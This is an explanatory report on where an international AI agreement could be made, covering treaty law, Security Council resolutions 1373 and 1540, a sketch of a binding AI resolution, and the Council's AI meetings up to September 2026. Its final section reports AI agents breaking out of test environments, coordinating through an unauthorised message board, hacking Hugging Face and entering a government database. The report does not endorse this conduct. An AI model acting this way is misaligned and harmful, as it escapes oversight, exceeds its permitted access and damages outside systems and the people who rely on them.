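# Venues for an International AI Agreement: the UN Security Council, the UN General Assembly, the G7 and Coalitions of the Willing

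## What a venue decides: legal force, speed and membership

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) sets out how governments have agreed to develop, use or restrain the technology. Its venue is the body or group in which they negotiate and adopt it. The four main venues are the United Nations Security Council, the United Nations General Assembly, the Group of Seven (G7), and the looser coalitions that willing states form for a single purpose. Depending on the venue, the same paragraph about testing AI models might become law for 193 countries or a promise that the next government drops.

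### Why consent comes first

No world parliament makes law for states, and a state is generally bound only by rules it has accepted. The Permanent Court of International Justice (1927), the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, gave the classic statement of this principle in the *Lotus* case. In August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish collier, killing eight Turkish nationals, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France objected that Turkey first had to point to a rule of international law allowing it to do so. The court sided with Turkey, reasoning that binding rules come from states' own free will, as expressed in treaties or generally accepted usage, and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". The court's power to hear the case also rested on consent, since France and Turkey had signed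 and ratified a special agreement to bring it.

A government that lets a company train a dangerous model therefore breaks no international rule on AI unless it has accepted one, though more general law, such as human rights law, still applies. A treaty rule can also bind states that never joined the treaty if it becomes customary law. That requires states to follow the rule widely and regard it as law, and there is little such practice for a technology as young as AI. Even the Security Council's binding decisions formally rest on consent, because states agree to carry them out when they join the UN.

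### From promise to treaty

The weakest form of agreement is a political commitment, a promise by states or companies that creates no legal obligation. One example is the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, from the first AI safety summit, held in Britain. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025), the declaration had 28 supporters, including the United States, China and the European Union, and warned that general-purpose AI could cause catastrophic harm.

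Soft law means non-binding texts that are meant to guide conduct, such as declarations, codes and recommendations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies, adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019, and Natorski counts 47 adherents, nine of them from outside the organisation. Soft law overlaps with political commitment, since a declaration can be both. A recommendation or code usually adds a standard of behaviour that a ministry can copy into its own rules.

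The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". A convention, protocol or pact can therefore be a treaty, while a document with a grand title may not be. The first binding international treaty on AI was a framework convention that links AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It came from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union.

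A treaty must go through several steps before its text becomes a legal duty, as the Council of Europe's AI convention shows. Adoption fixes the wording but binds nobody to the substance. The Council of Europe then opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024. It had 18 signatories by 9 December 2025, as the digital-policy project CADE reported in *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe's AI Framework Convention* (2025). Where a treaty requires ratification, as this one does, a signatory is only obliged not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose while deciding whether to ratify.

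A state ratifies a treaty when it formally accepts one it has signed, often after a vote in its parliament. A state that never signed can sometimes join later by accession, which has the same legal effect (International Atomic Energy Agency, *Glossary of select depositary terms*). The European Union ratified the AI convention on 15 May 2026, about twenty months after signing it (Council of Europe, 2026). Canada, Iceland, Israel and Japan have also signed, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a status list with entries up to June 2026, shows no ratification by any of them.

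The last step is entry into force, when a treaty begins to bind its parties. The AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to the European law journal eucrim. Negotiators set such thresholds because, without one or some other agreed rule, a treaty enters into force only once every negotiating state has consented, so a single slow parliament could hold up all the rest.

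### Three measures

**Legal force** concerns which states an agreement binds and what follows a breach. Under the Vienna Convention, parties must perform a treaty in good faith, and a government cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. A state outside the treaty has no obligations under it unless it accepts them in writing. A state can also join with a reservation that exempts it from particular clauses, provided the treaty allows this and the reservation does not defeat the treaty's purpose.

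If a party breaks a treaty, the others can demand that it stop and repair the damage, and after a serious breach they may suspend or end the treaty. They can take the dispute to a court only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction, as France and Turkey did in the *Lotus* case. A state that breaks a political commitment faces criticism, and loses trust and perhaps favours. These consequences can be serious, but the other signatories have no legal claim.

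**Speed** should be measured over two periods, from the formal start of work to an adopted text and from adoption to legal effect. For the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the first period took about two and a half years, from the General Assembly's call for a conference in December 1966 to the adoption of the text in May 1969. The convention then took until January 1980 to enter into force. The first period becomes twenty years if it is counted from 1949, when the UN's International Law Commission was already working on the subject. Political commitments have no second period because they never take legal effect, so a simple comparison of speed makes declarations look better.

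How quickly an AI agreement needs to take effect depends on how fast the technology advances. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, task length doubled three to five times in the twenty months between the EU's signature of the AI convention and its ratification.

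**Membership** covers who negotiates an agreement, who can block it and who is bound by it, and these groups often differ. Natorski reports that the Council of Europe's 46 members drafted the AI convention with the organisation's observers, including the United States and Japan, and six other states, including Australia and Uruguay. At least 57 states and the EU therefore took part, but the convention had 18 signatories fifteen months after it opened for signature. States can also exercise blocking power informally. The negotiators excluded outside observers from the most sensitive stage at the request of the United States, which did not want states' positions made public.

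Companies train most of the AI models that worry governments, but a treaty ordinarily places duties on states. It binds a company only when a state turns those duties into national rules. Companies can join a political commitment directly, because its participants need not be states.

### The four venues

The Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and any one of them can veto a resolution. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council is responsible for international peace and security. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can impose measures on states that never voted for them, which none of the other three venues can do.

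All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, and each has one vote. Its resolutions to states are recommendations. It can also adopt the text of a treaty, but each state then decides whether to ratify it. The Assembly can set up standing processes too, such as the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe that session as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 states alongside companies, researchers and civil society.

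The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat. The presidency rotates every year, and its holder largely sets the agenda. Natorski traces the group's work on AI to successive Japanese, Italian and Canadian presidencies. That work led to the voluntary Hiroshima texts of 2023. At Évian in June 2026 the leaders adopted nine declarations, none of them a treaty.

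A coalition of the willing is a self-selected group of states that acts without the mandate of a standing organisation. Usually one government drafts a text and invites others to sign. The United States launched Pax Silica this way in December 2025, with a non-binding declaration on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues counted 24 signatories after its second summit in June 2026. A coalition can also become a more permanent body. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier.

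| Venue | Members | Decision rule | Legal effect of what it adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | 15 states: the permanent five and ten elected | Nine votes in favour and, except on procedure, no veto | Decisions bind all 193 UN members; recommendations and statements do not |
| General Assembly | 193 states | One vote each: two-thirds on important questions, otherwise a simple majority; often consensus | Recommendations to states; a treaty text binds only the states that ratify it |
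| G7 | Seven states, with the EU taking part | Consensus | Political commitments and soft law |
| Coalition of the willing | Whichever states join | The founders agree a text; each other state signs or stays out | Usually a political commitment; a treaty if the members make one and consent to it |

Membership matters more for AI than for most subjects because so few countries build the technology. The strongest models come from companies in the United States, and the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, come from China. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the UN panel's figures. AI's effects still reach other countries, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) argues for international agreements partly on the ground that no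 jurisdiction can contain AI's harms within its borders. The G7 includes the United States, the main home of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), but not China, the second-largest AI power. Both countries are on the Security Council, each with a veto. Both also vote in the General Assembly, but neither has to follow the result.

### Binding, precise and enforced are three different things

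A binding text can still settle very little, so the table's last column is not a ranking. Parties to the Council of Europe's convention must keep activities across the life of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This is a legal duty once the treaty is in force for a state, but governments could disagree in good faith about whether it requires a state to test a new model before release, and for how long.

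Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Scholefield and colleagues describe framework conventions as a two-step method in which states first accept broad duties, then settle the details in later agreements called protocols. The UN's climate convention began that way, with the aim of stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. The method makes it easier for reluctant states to join, but they may never agree on the protocols.

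A commitment can also be precise without being legally binding. In June 2026 the US president signed an executive order that sets up a voluntary scheme under which AI developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. The scheme is domestic, but states could use the same wording in an international declaration. If a company promised the full 30 days and gave ten, the shortfall would be obvious, but nobody would have a legal remedy, and the company could withdraw its promise the following week.

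The wording of either text does little to enforce it. Enforcement requires someone to check what states and companies do and to penalize violations, which can happen without a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a proposal by the governance researcher Robert Trager and others for an international body that would certify whether states meet common AI standards. To keep their certificates, states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. A government outside the scheme would have no legal duty to join, but it could lose access to markets by staying out. Whether this would be a stronger agreement than a vague treaty depends mostly on how much of the AI trade involves the participating states.

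## When a Security Council resolution binds every state

A binding Security Council decision applies to all UN members, including the 178 with no seat on the Council, and does not have to wait for national parliaments to ratify it. The Council usually aims such decisions at one country or armed group, but in 2001 and 2004 it ordered every government to pass certain criminal laws. Those two resolutions are the main precedents for a binding global rule on AI.

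### From a threat to a duty

The Security Council's power to bind every state rests on four articles of the United Nations Charter. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define these terms, so the Council has wide discretion. According to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, a guide to the Council's practice, the Council must make this finding before it takes any enforcement measure.

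Article 41 then lets the Council decide on measures short of armed force. Its examples are familiar sanctions, such as cutting trade, transport and communications or breaking off diplomatic relations. The words "may include" introduce the list, so the Council can choose other measures too. Armed force falls under Article 42, which the Council did not use in either precedent.

UN members are legally bound to carry out the Council's decisions, including ones they voted against, because they agreed to do so in Article 25 of the Charter. The Charter normally bars the UN from intervening in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, which would seem to include how a country regulates its software companies. But it makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, so a government cannot easily object to those measures on that ground.

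When a state's duties under the UN Charter conflict with its duties under another treaty, Article 103 gives the Charter duties priority. Suppose the Council ordered states to stop selling advanced AI chips to unlicensed buyers. A state would have to stop those sales even if it had promised its neighbour free trade in chips, and the neighbour could not use the trade agreement to insist on delivery. An AI treaty among twenty countries would not have this priority over other treaties.

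### Which paragraphs bind

One resolution can contain orders, requests and expressions of concern, so lawyers read it paragraph by paragraph. The phrase "decides that all States shall" signals an order, while "calls upon" normally signals a request. The verb alone does not settle whether a paragraph is binding, according to the leading authority, the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on Namibia (1971).

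South Africa kept governing Namibia after the UN ended its mandate. In resolution 276 of 1970, the Council declared South Africa's presence illegal and called upon states to avoid dealings that conflicted with that declaration. One of the two arguments the court considered against a duty to comply was that Article 25 covers only enforcement measures under Chapter VII. The court found no support for this in the Charter and pointed out that other articles already make enforcement measures binding, so Article 25 would be superfluous if it did nothing more.

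The other argument was that the resolution only urged states to act, without requiring it. The court answered that whether a resolution is binding depends on its terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions it invokes, and any other circumstances that help to show its legal effect. On that basis, the court held that the key paragraphs bound every UN member, although the Council had only "called upon" states to act.

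The judges in the Namibia opinion split eleven to four on what other UN members had to do, and advisory opinions do not themselves bind states. A government therefore has a good argument that a "calls upon" paragraph is not binding, though it could lose because of the Namibia opinion. A drafter who wants certainty will write "decides" and invoke Chapter VII.

### Resolution 1373 and terrorist money

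The first of the two precedents, resolution 1373, came seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Council met at 10:50 p.m., adopted the resolution unanimously and finished at 10:53, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). Its members had evidently settled the text beforehand. The preamble went much further than the occasion required by treating any act of international terrorism as a threat to peace and security, which allowed the Council to respond to the attacks with permanent rules for every state.

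The Council "decided" that all states must make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist acts. They must freeze the assets of people who commit or attempt such acts, and stop anyone on their territory from making funds or financial services available to them. They must also deny terrorists safe haven, punish terrorism as a serious offence and help other countries' investigations. The Council "called upon" states to take further steps, including sharing intelligence and joining the existing treaties on terrorism, such as a 1999 convention on terrorist financing. A state could therefore stay out of that convention, but it still had to outlaw terrorist financing.

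The resolution set up a committee of all fifteen Council members to monitor what states did, and asked every government to report to the committee within 90 days. The resolution did not define terrorism, which left much of its scope to national law.

The Council's counter-terrorism machinery has lasted. In September 2026, the Council marked 25 years since the September 11 attacks and prepared its first formal statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) says talks on the statement were reportedly tense, partly because of its language on new technology.

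### Resolution 1540 and weapons of mass destruction

The Council negotiated its next general resolution much more slowly. In 2003 President George W. Bush told the General Assembly that the United States would seek a resolution to criminalise the spread of weapons of mass destruction by non-state actors. According to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, an account by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, an American draft was circulating among the permanent five by December, and they debated it for months before the ten elected members saw it. Pakistan, then an elected member, complained of this "long process of restricted consultations" at the meeting where the Council adopted the resolution, according to the United Nations record.

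*Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004) gives the fullest legal account of what followed. On 22 April 2004 the Council, unusually, debated the draft in public, and more than thirty non-member states commented on it. Many wanted a stronger commitment to disarmament, which the adopted text mentions only in its preamble. Pakistan feared that a Chapter VII text with the words "combat by all means" could be used to justify force. The British representative replied that the draft authorised no enforcement action, and that any such action would need a new Council decision. Under the Namibia test, such an assurance counts as evidence of what the resolution means.

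After a few changes, the Council adopted resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April, less than five months after the December draft began to circulate. The text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), imposes three main duties. States must not support non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must adopt and enforce laws against such activity and its financing. They must also set up domestic controls on the weapons and related materials, including accounting, physical protection, border checks and export controls.

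A footnote defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst note that this covers even an ordinary company that ships chemical weapons without government permission. A company with permission falls outside the definition, but the domestic controls still apply to it.

The Council also took care not to overturn existing law. Under Article 103, a careless phrase in the resolution could have overridden the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so one paragraph provides that nothing in the resolution alters the rights and duties of their parties. That paragraph also left the five permanent members' nuclear arsenals unaffected.

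### How far states have complied

In Resolution 1540, the Council created a committee of all its members for two years and called upon states to report to it within six months. In 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate to November 2032, according to WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal 'shows Security Council flexibility'* (2022). At a briefing in 2026, all Council members stressed that the resolution was still relevant, according to *1540er* (2026), a newsletter of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

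Formal compliance is high, though it came slowly. By March 2026, 185 states had filed a first report and 157 had named an official contact point, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). Eight had filed nothing, more than 21 years after the deadline. According to a United Nations summary of a Council meeting in August 2025, only 48 states had presented plans for carrying out the main provisions, and 24 had asked for help.

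Some of the delay comes from a lack of staff and money. In a 2007 Council debate, South Africa, Indonesia, El Salvador, Pakistan and Peru argued that small states find the reporting difficult. A country has the same legal duties as France even if it has no nuclear industry and only a handful of government lawyers.

These figures count reports in which governments describe their own laws, and the resolution gives the committee no right to inspect anything. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly self-reporting can fail. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed the work. Resolution 1540 might do better against smugglers, since most governments want to catch them, but the reporting totals cannot show whether it does.

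The committee's experts also depend on agreement among governments. Security Council Report found that only six of the nine expert posts were filled. Any committee member can block the experts' proposals, and in November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings. Russia wants the committee to direct the experts strictly, while the United States wants less oversight. A full review of how states have carried out the resolution is due by December 2027.

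### The argument for a resolution on frontier AI

The case for using the same power on AI has four premises:

1. The Council may treat a general danger, and not only a particular crisis, as a threat to the peace.
2. Frontier AI is a danger of that kind.
3. The Council has the power to answer it with general duties on all states.
4. States would carry those duties out.

If the first three hold, the Council could lawfully adopt a binding AI resolution. The fourth decides whether it would be worth the trouble.

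#### General dangers as threats to the peace

Article 39 covers "any threat to the peace" and does not require the threat to come from a named country. But Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that until 2001, Council action under Chapter VII had concerned particular situations. Even the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda dealt with specific conflicts. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 instead addressed a type of behaviour wherever it might occur.

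The objection is that a threat has to exist before the Council can act on it, because Article 39 would set no limit if every conceivable future harm counted. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, argued in 2004 that the danger of non-state actors spreading such weapons was not imminent and that existing treaties could deal with it, as RFE/RL reported.

The best reply is that the Council adopted resolution 1540 anyway, with Pakistan voting in favour, and has kept the system going for more than two decades. This premise is probably safe legally. But both precedents followed an event that made the danger hard to dispute. One came after the attacks on New York and Washington, and the other came soon after Pakistan admitted that the father of its nuclear programme had been involved in a network selling nuclear parts to North Korea and Libya. AI has had no comparable event, and without one a proposal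 may not get enough votes even if its legal basis is sound.

#### Whether frontier AI qualifies

A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, makes the strongest claim for AI as a security threat. It argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could escape all control, strip every state of its sovereignty and extinguish humanity. If that is right, superintelligence is clearly a threat to international peace.

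Governments do not agree that it is right, and AI is hard to classify because the same model can help one user write software and another attack a power grid, whereas nerve gas has no innocent use. The Council has done little to work out what AI means for Article 39. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, described the question as underdeveloped and listed it among five gaps in the Council's ability to deal with AI.

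Supporters could respond by narrowing the finding, so that the Council declares a threat only where non-state actors use frontier AI to build biological weapons or attack essential services. Resolution 1540 already covers technology with both civilian and military uses. Its controls extend to "related materials", which include technology on a country's own control list that could be used to design or produce a prohibited weapon. Under that wording, a state that put a biological design model on its list would arguably already have to control it.

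A narrow finding would be easier to defend, but it would not cover the danger the RUSI commentary describes, because a company that loses control of its own model is not a terrorist and may have broken no law.

#### The Council as world legislator

The deepest legal dispute is over whether the Council's fifteen members may make general law for all other states. India, which had no vote on resolution 1540, supported the aim of keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* (2004), written on the eve of the vote, India described the draft as a further step in a process it had begun in the General Assembly. But it objected to the method, and a United Nations summary of the open debate records its concern that Council legislation, combined with Chapter VII, could upset the balance between the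 Council and the Assembly. Iran's representative, Danesh-Yazdi, went further, arguing in *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation* that the Charter gives the Council no authority to act as a "global legislature" that imposes duties on states without their participation.

The Charter offers this side some support. The examples in Article 41 are ways to put pressure on a wrongdoer, unlike a duty to pass criminal laws. Article 26 tells the Council to draw up plans for regulating armaments but has it submit them to UN members, which suggests that the drafters expected states to approve general rules on weapons themselves. Fairness is also a problem, because the five permanent members can veto any rule that would restrain them and vote for rules that restrain others.

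Defenders of general legislation by the Council can point out that the list of measures in Article 41 is not exhaustive, and that members gave the Council primary responsibility for peace so that it could act promptly. Article 26 concerns long-term plans for armaments and does not mention Chapter VII. In its Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice referred to a 1947 statement that the Charter's basic purposes and principles are the only limits on the Council's powers. The opinion gives defenders only limited support, because the case concerned one territory and did not raise the question of general legislation.

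State practice since 2004 favours the defenders. When 185 governments report under a resolution, they treat it as law, whatever they said in the debate. Some kept objecting to the Council's legislative role, as Indonesia did in 2007. But no court has struck down either resolution, and lawyers disagree about whether any court could. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that a Council resolution must count as valid unless the International Court of Justice takes up a case and finds otherwise. An AI resolution would very likely have the same legal standing. The objection that the Council is acting as a legislator would probably do more damage before adoption, by losing the resolution votes and goodwill, than it could do afterwards in court.

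#### Whether states would carry it out

The United States, whose cooperation matters most, has been openly hostile to the idea. At a Council meeting in September 2025, its delegate, Michael Kratsios, said the country would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The United States could veto a draft resolution, so its opposition is an obstacle to adoption as well as to compliance.

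Chesterman (2025) argues in *Silicon Sovereigns* that states outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. When they do try to apply existing law to technology companies, the companies' lawyers outmatch theirs. A government in this position might file a report with the UN and then enforce very little.

A universal rule would remove part of that fear, since competitors abroad would face the same duty. But it would reassure governments only if they believed their rivals were obeying, and a committee that collects reports cannot show them that. The rule would also need a way to check compliance, such as inspections of data centres, which resolution 1540 does not provide. There would be fewer places to watch for AI than for chemicals and pathogens, because very few countries host the computing power that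 frontier models need.

Resolutions 1373 and 1540 are also limited as precedents, because they required governments to act against terrorists and traffickers whom nearly all of them already wanted to stop. A limit on training frontier models would restrict some of the most valuable companies in the United States and China. The record of resolution 1540 therefore gives some reason to expect cooperation against terrorists who misuse AI, but almost no reason to expect the leading AI powers to slow their own development.

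### What a resolution could contain

Published proposals come close to this idea, but most rely on other instruments. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Thoughts on yesterday's UN Security Council meeting on AI*, proposes that the Council put together a non-proliferation treaty on artificial general intelligence, which states would presumably still have to ratify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a full draft treaty whose parties would ban superintelligence at home and deny non-parties access to the relevant chips. The RUSI commentary recommends that Britain pass its own ban and then build a coalition of states behind a global one. *Aware but Unwired*, the most cautious of the four, argues for better use of the Council's existing tools, because the permanent members do not agree enough to create even a new AI committee.

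None of these is a draft Chapter VII resolution. In one modelled on resolution 1540, the Council would need to find a threat to the peace and invoke Chapter VII in the preamble. Four operative paragraphs might then follow. In them, a "covered model" means an AI model above an agreed level of capability or computing power.

| Illustrative paragraph | Would it bind? | Who would have to act | National law required |
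|---|---|---|---|
| 1. *Decides* that all States shall give no support to anyone who trains a covered model without a licence | Yes | Governments, including the laboratories and computing centres they fund | Often no new statute, but new conditions on grants and public computing |
| 2. *Decides* that all States shall prohibit the unlicensed training or release of covered models, and punish violations | Yes | Governments; developers once the national law is in force | A licensing law, an authority to run it, and penalties |
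| 3. *Decides* that all States shall keep account of large clusters of AI chips, protect covered models from theft and control exports of both | Yes | Governments; data-centre owners, developers and exporters through national law | A register of data centres, security rules and additions to export-control lists |
| 4. *Calls upon* all States to share test results and reports of accidents, and to negotiate a treaty on frontier AI | Probably not | Any government that chooses to | None |

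Like a treaty, the paragraphs would bind companies only through national law. If a developer trained a covered model in a country that had never passed the licensing law, the country would be in breach of the Charter, but the developer might have done nothing illegal. Governments that plan to ignore the fourth paragraph face a small legal risk, because a court applying the Namibia test could still find that it imposes a duty if the debates before the vote showed that the Council intended one.

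Defining a covered model would be harder than defining a chemical weapon, for which the drafters of resolution 1540 could rely on existing treaties. A threshold based on computing power would soon be out of date as developers found ways to build equally capable models with less of it. The Council could let its committee revise the threshold, but if the committee worked like the 1540 Committee, any one member could block a change. It could also let each government write its own list of covered models, but a country that wanted to attract AI companies would then have a reason to keep its list short.

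The larger gap is that a government could license its leading developer to train whatever it liked, or build the model in a military laboratory, and still comply with all four paragraphs. The Council could close this gap by borrowing from the 2025 draft treaty, in which each party promises not to develop superintelligence itself. That promise would also restrain the permanent five, who have used much gentler language when their own conduct was at issue. Resolution 1887 of 2009 addressed nuclear disarmament and testing, where the permanent five would have had to change their own behaviour, and it only "called upon" states to negotiate reductions and refrain from nuclear tests.

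## The veto and the Security Council's meetings on AI

Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a draft resolution, so they do not depend on mild wording to protect themselves. They cannot, however, veto a meeting. Between July 2023 and November 2026 the Council held at least five formal meetings that dealt with AI, and in December 2026 it adopted a resolution with a paragraph on the subject.

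### Nine votes and no veto

Article 27 of the UN Charter gives each of the Security Council's fifteen members one vote. Procedural decisions need nine votes in favour, and nobody can veto them. All other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so a draft with fourteen votes in favour still fails if a permanent member such as France votes against it.

That phrase, read literally, would require all five permanent members to vote yes, but the Council has long interpreted it to let a resolution pass when a permanent member abstains. In the Namibia case, South Africa argued that the Council's request for an opinion from the International Court of Justice was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. The court disagreed, since the Council's members had consistently accepted that an abstention is not a veto.

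Resolution 2826 passed in 2026 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2026). Abstaining lets a government avoid endorsing a text without being blamed for blocking it, though any binding decisions still apply to that government.

The elected members have some blocking power too. A draft needs nine of the fifteen votes, so it fails if seven members abstain or vote no. Even a text that the United States and China had agreed on would need seven more votes.

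The veto does not apply to procedural matters such as calling a meeting or choosing its speakers, so a permanent member that opposes any rule on AI cannot use it to stop the Council from discussing one. The Council's presidency rotates every month, and the country holding it usually devotes a meeting to a subject of its choice. AI has reached the agenda mostly this way.

### What each kind of meeting or text can do

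| Format | Who has to agree | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing or open debate | Nine members, if anyone objects to holding it | Puts evidence and national positions on the official record |
| Arria-formula meeting | Only the members that host it | Lets members hear outsiders informally; adopts nothing |
| Presidential statement | All fifteen members | Gives the whole Council's agreed view, normally without legal force |
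| Resolution | Nine members, with no veto | Can set up bodies, impose sanctions and bind all UN members |

At a briefing, invited speakers address the Council's members. In an open debate, states outside the Council can also speak. Arria-formula meetings, named after Diego Arria, a Venezuelan ambassador who began them in 1992, do not count as Council meetings.

A presidential statement can be harder to get than a resolution because any of the Council's fifteen members can block one, including an elected member with no veto, and a reluctant government cannot abstain. Language on new technology was already one of the points of disagreement over the September 2026 statement on terrorism.

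### The first meetings, 2023 to 2025

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it. In *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, Cleverly called the meeting historic and said the biggest changes from AI were still to come. China warned that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*.

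China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, also used the meeting to complain about venues. He accused an unnamed developed country of building "exclusive small clubs" to hold back other countries' technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *China hits out at 'a certain country'*.

In December 2024, the United States convened the second formal meeting, under Secretary of State Antony Blinken. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li briefed the members. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, Kariuki, praised American leadership on AI governance, including the first General Assembly resolution on AI.

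Members had also begun to meet informally. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) describes an Arria-formula meeting, partly on AI and hate speech, that Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised in December 2023. Greece led another on 4 April 2025.

South Korea brought AI back to the formal agenda on 24 September 2025, when President Lee Jae Myung chaired an open debate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Yejin Choi gave briefings. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that members disagreed over whether to centralise governance or leave it to national frameworks. The American delegate made the "totally reject" statement there, which is now an obstacle to a binding resolution.

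None of these meetings led to a resolution or presidential statement on AI. The closest outcome was a joint statement on AI and peace that Slovenia issued on 31 December 2025, its last day as a member, with the support of France, Denmark and Greece. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that the statement acknowledged significant risks from irresponsible use. But a joint statement represents only the governments that support it, in this case four of the Council's fifteen members, of which only France is permanent.

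### Frontier AI before the Council, 23 September 2026

France used its presidency in September 2026 to convene the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI had just described a serious incident in July. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models.

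*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its own models reached outside systems during similar tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. These incidents were far smaller than the shocks that preceded resolutions 1373 and 1540, but they made it harder to call loss of control a purely theoretical danger.

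France argued that AI makes it easier to acquire cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses, which would bring AI within the Council's remit. Liberia's ambassador made the broader claim that any technology that affects war-fighting, sovereignty and geopolitical stability is "squarely within the purview of the Council", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

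Four outsiders briefed the meeting: Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) had reported that the two Chinese companies were also expected. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese news report on the meeting, lists neither among the invited speakers.

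Bengio named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared mechanism for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Stanciuc reports that he also called for licensing of frontier AI. He rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

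Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align and monitor them and keep them safe. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and experts to warn each other of new vulnerabilities. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions.

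Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems, so that states could assess frontier models and check whether others were keeping their promises. Third, he proposed common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents.

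Delangue warned against frightening, science-fiction accounts of AI, and thought the greater danger was a few companies and countries controlling powerful AI. He still suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do. All four speakers wanted some form of incident reporting or disclosure.

Incident reporting is also among the easier requests for the Council to meet, because it could ask or order states to report incidents without limiting what anyone builds. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons could build on resolution 1540, with added duties to test whether models can make such weapons.

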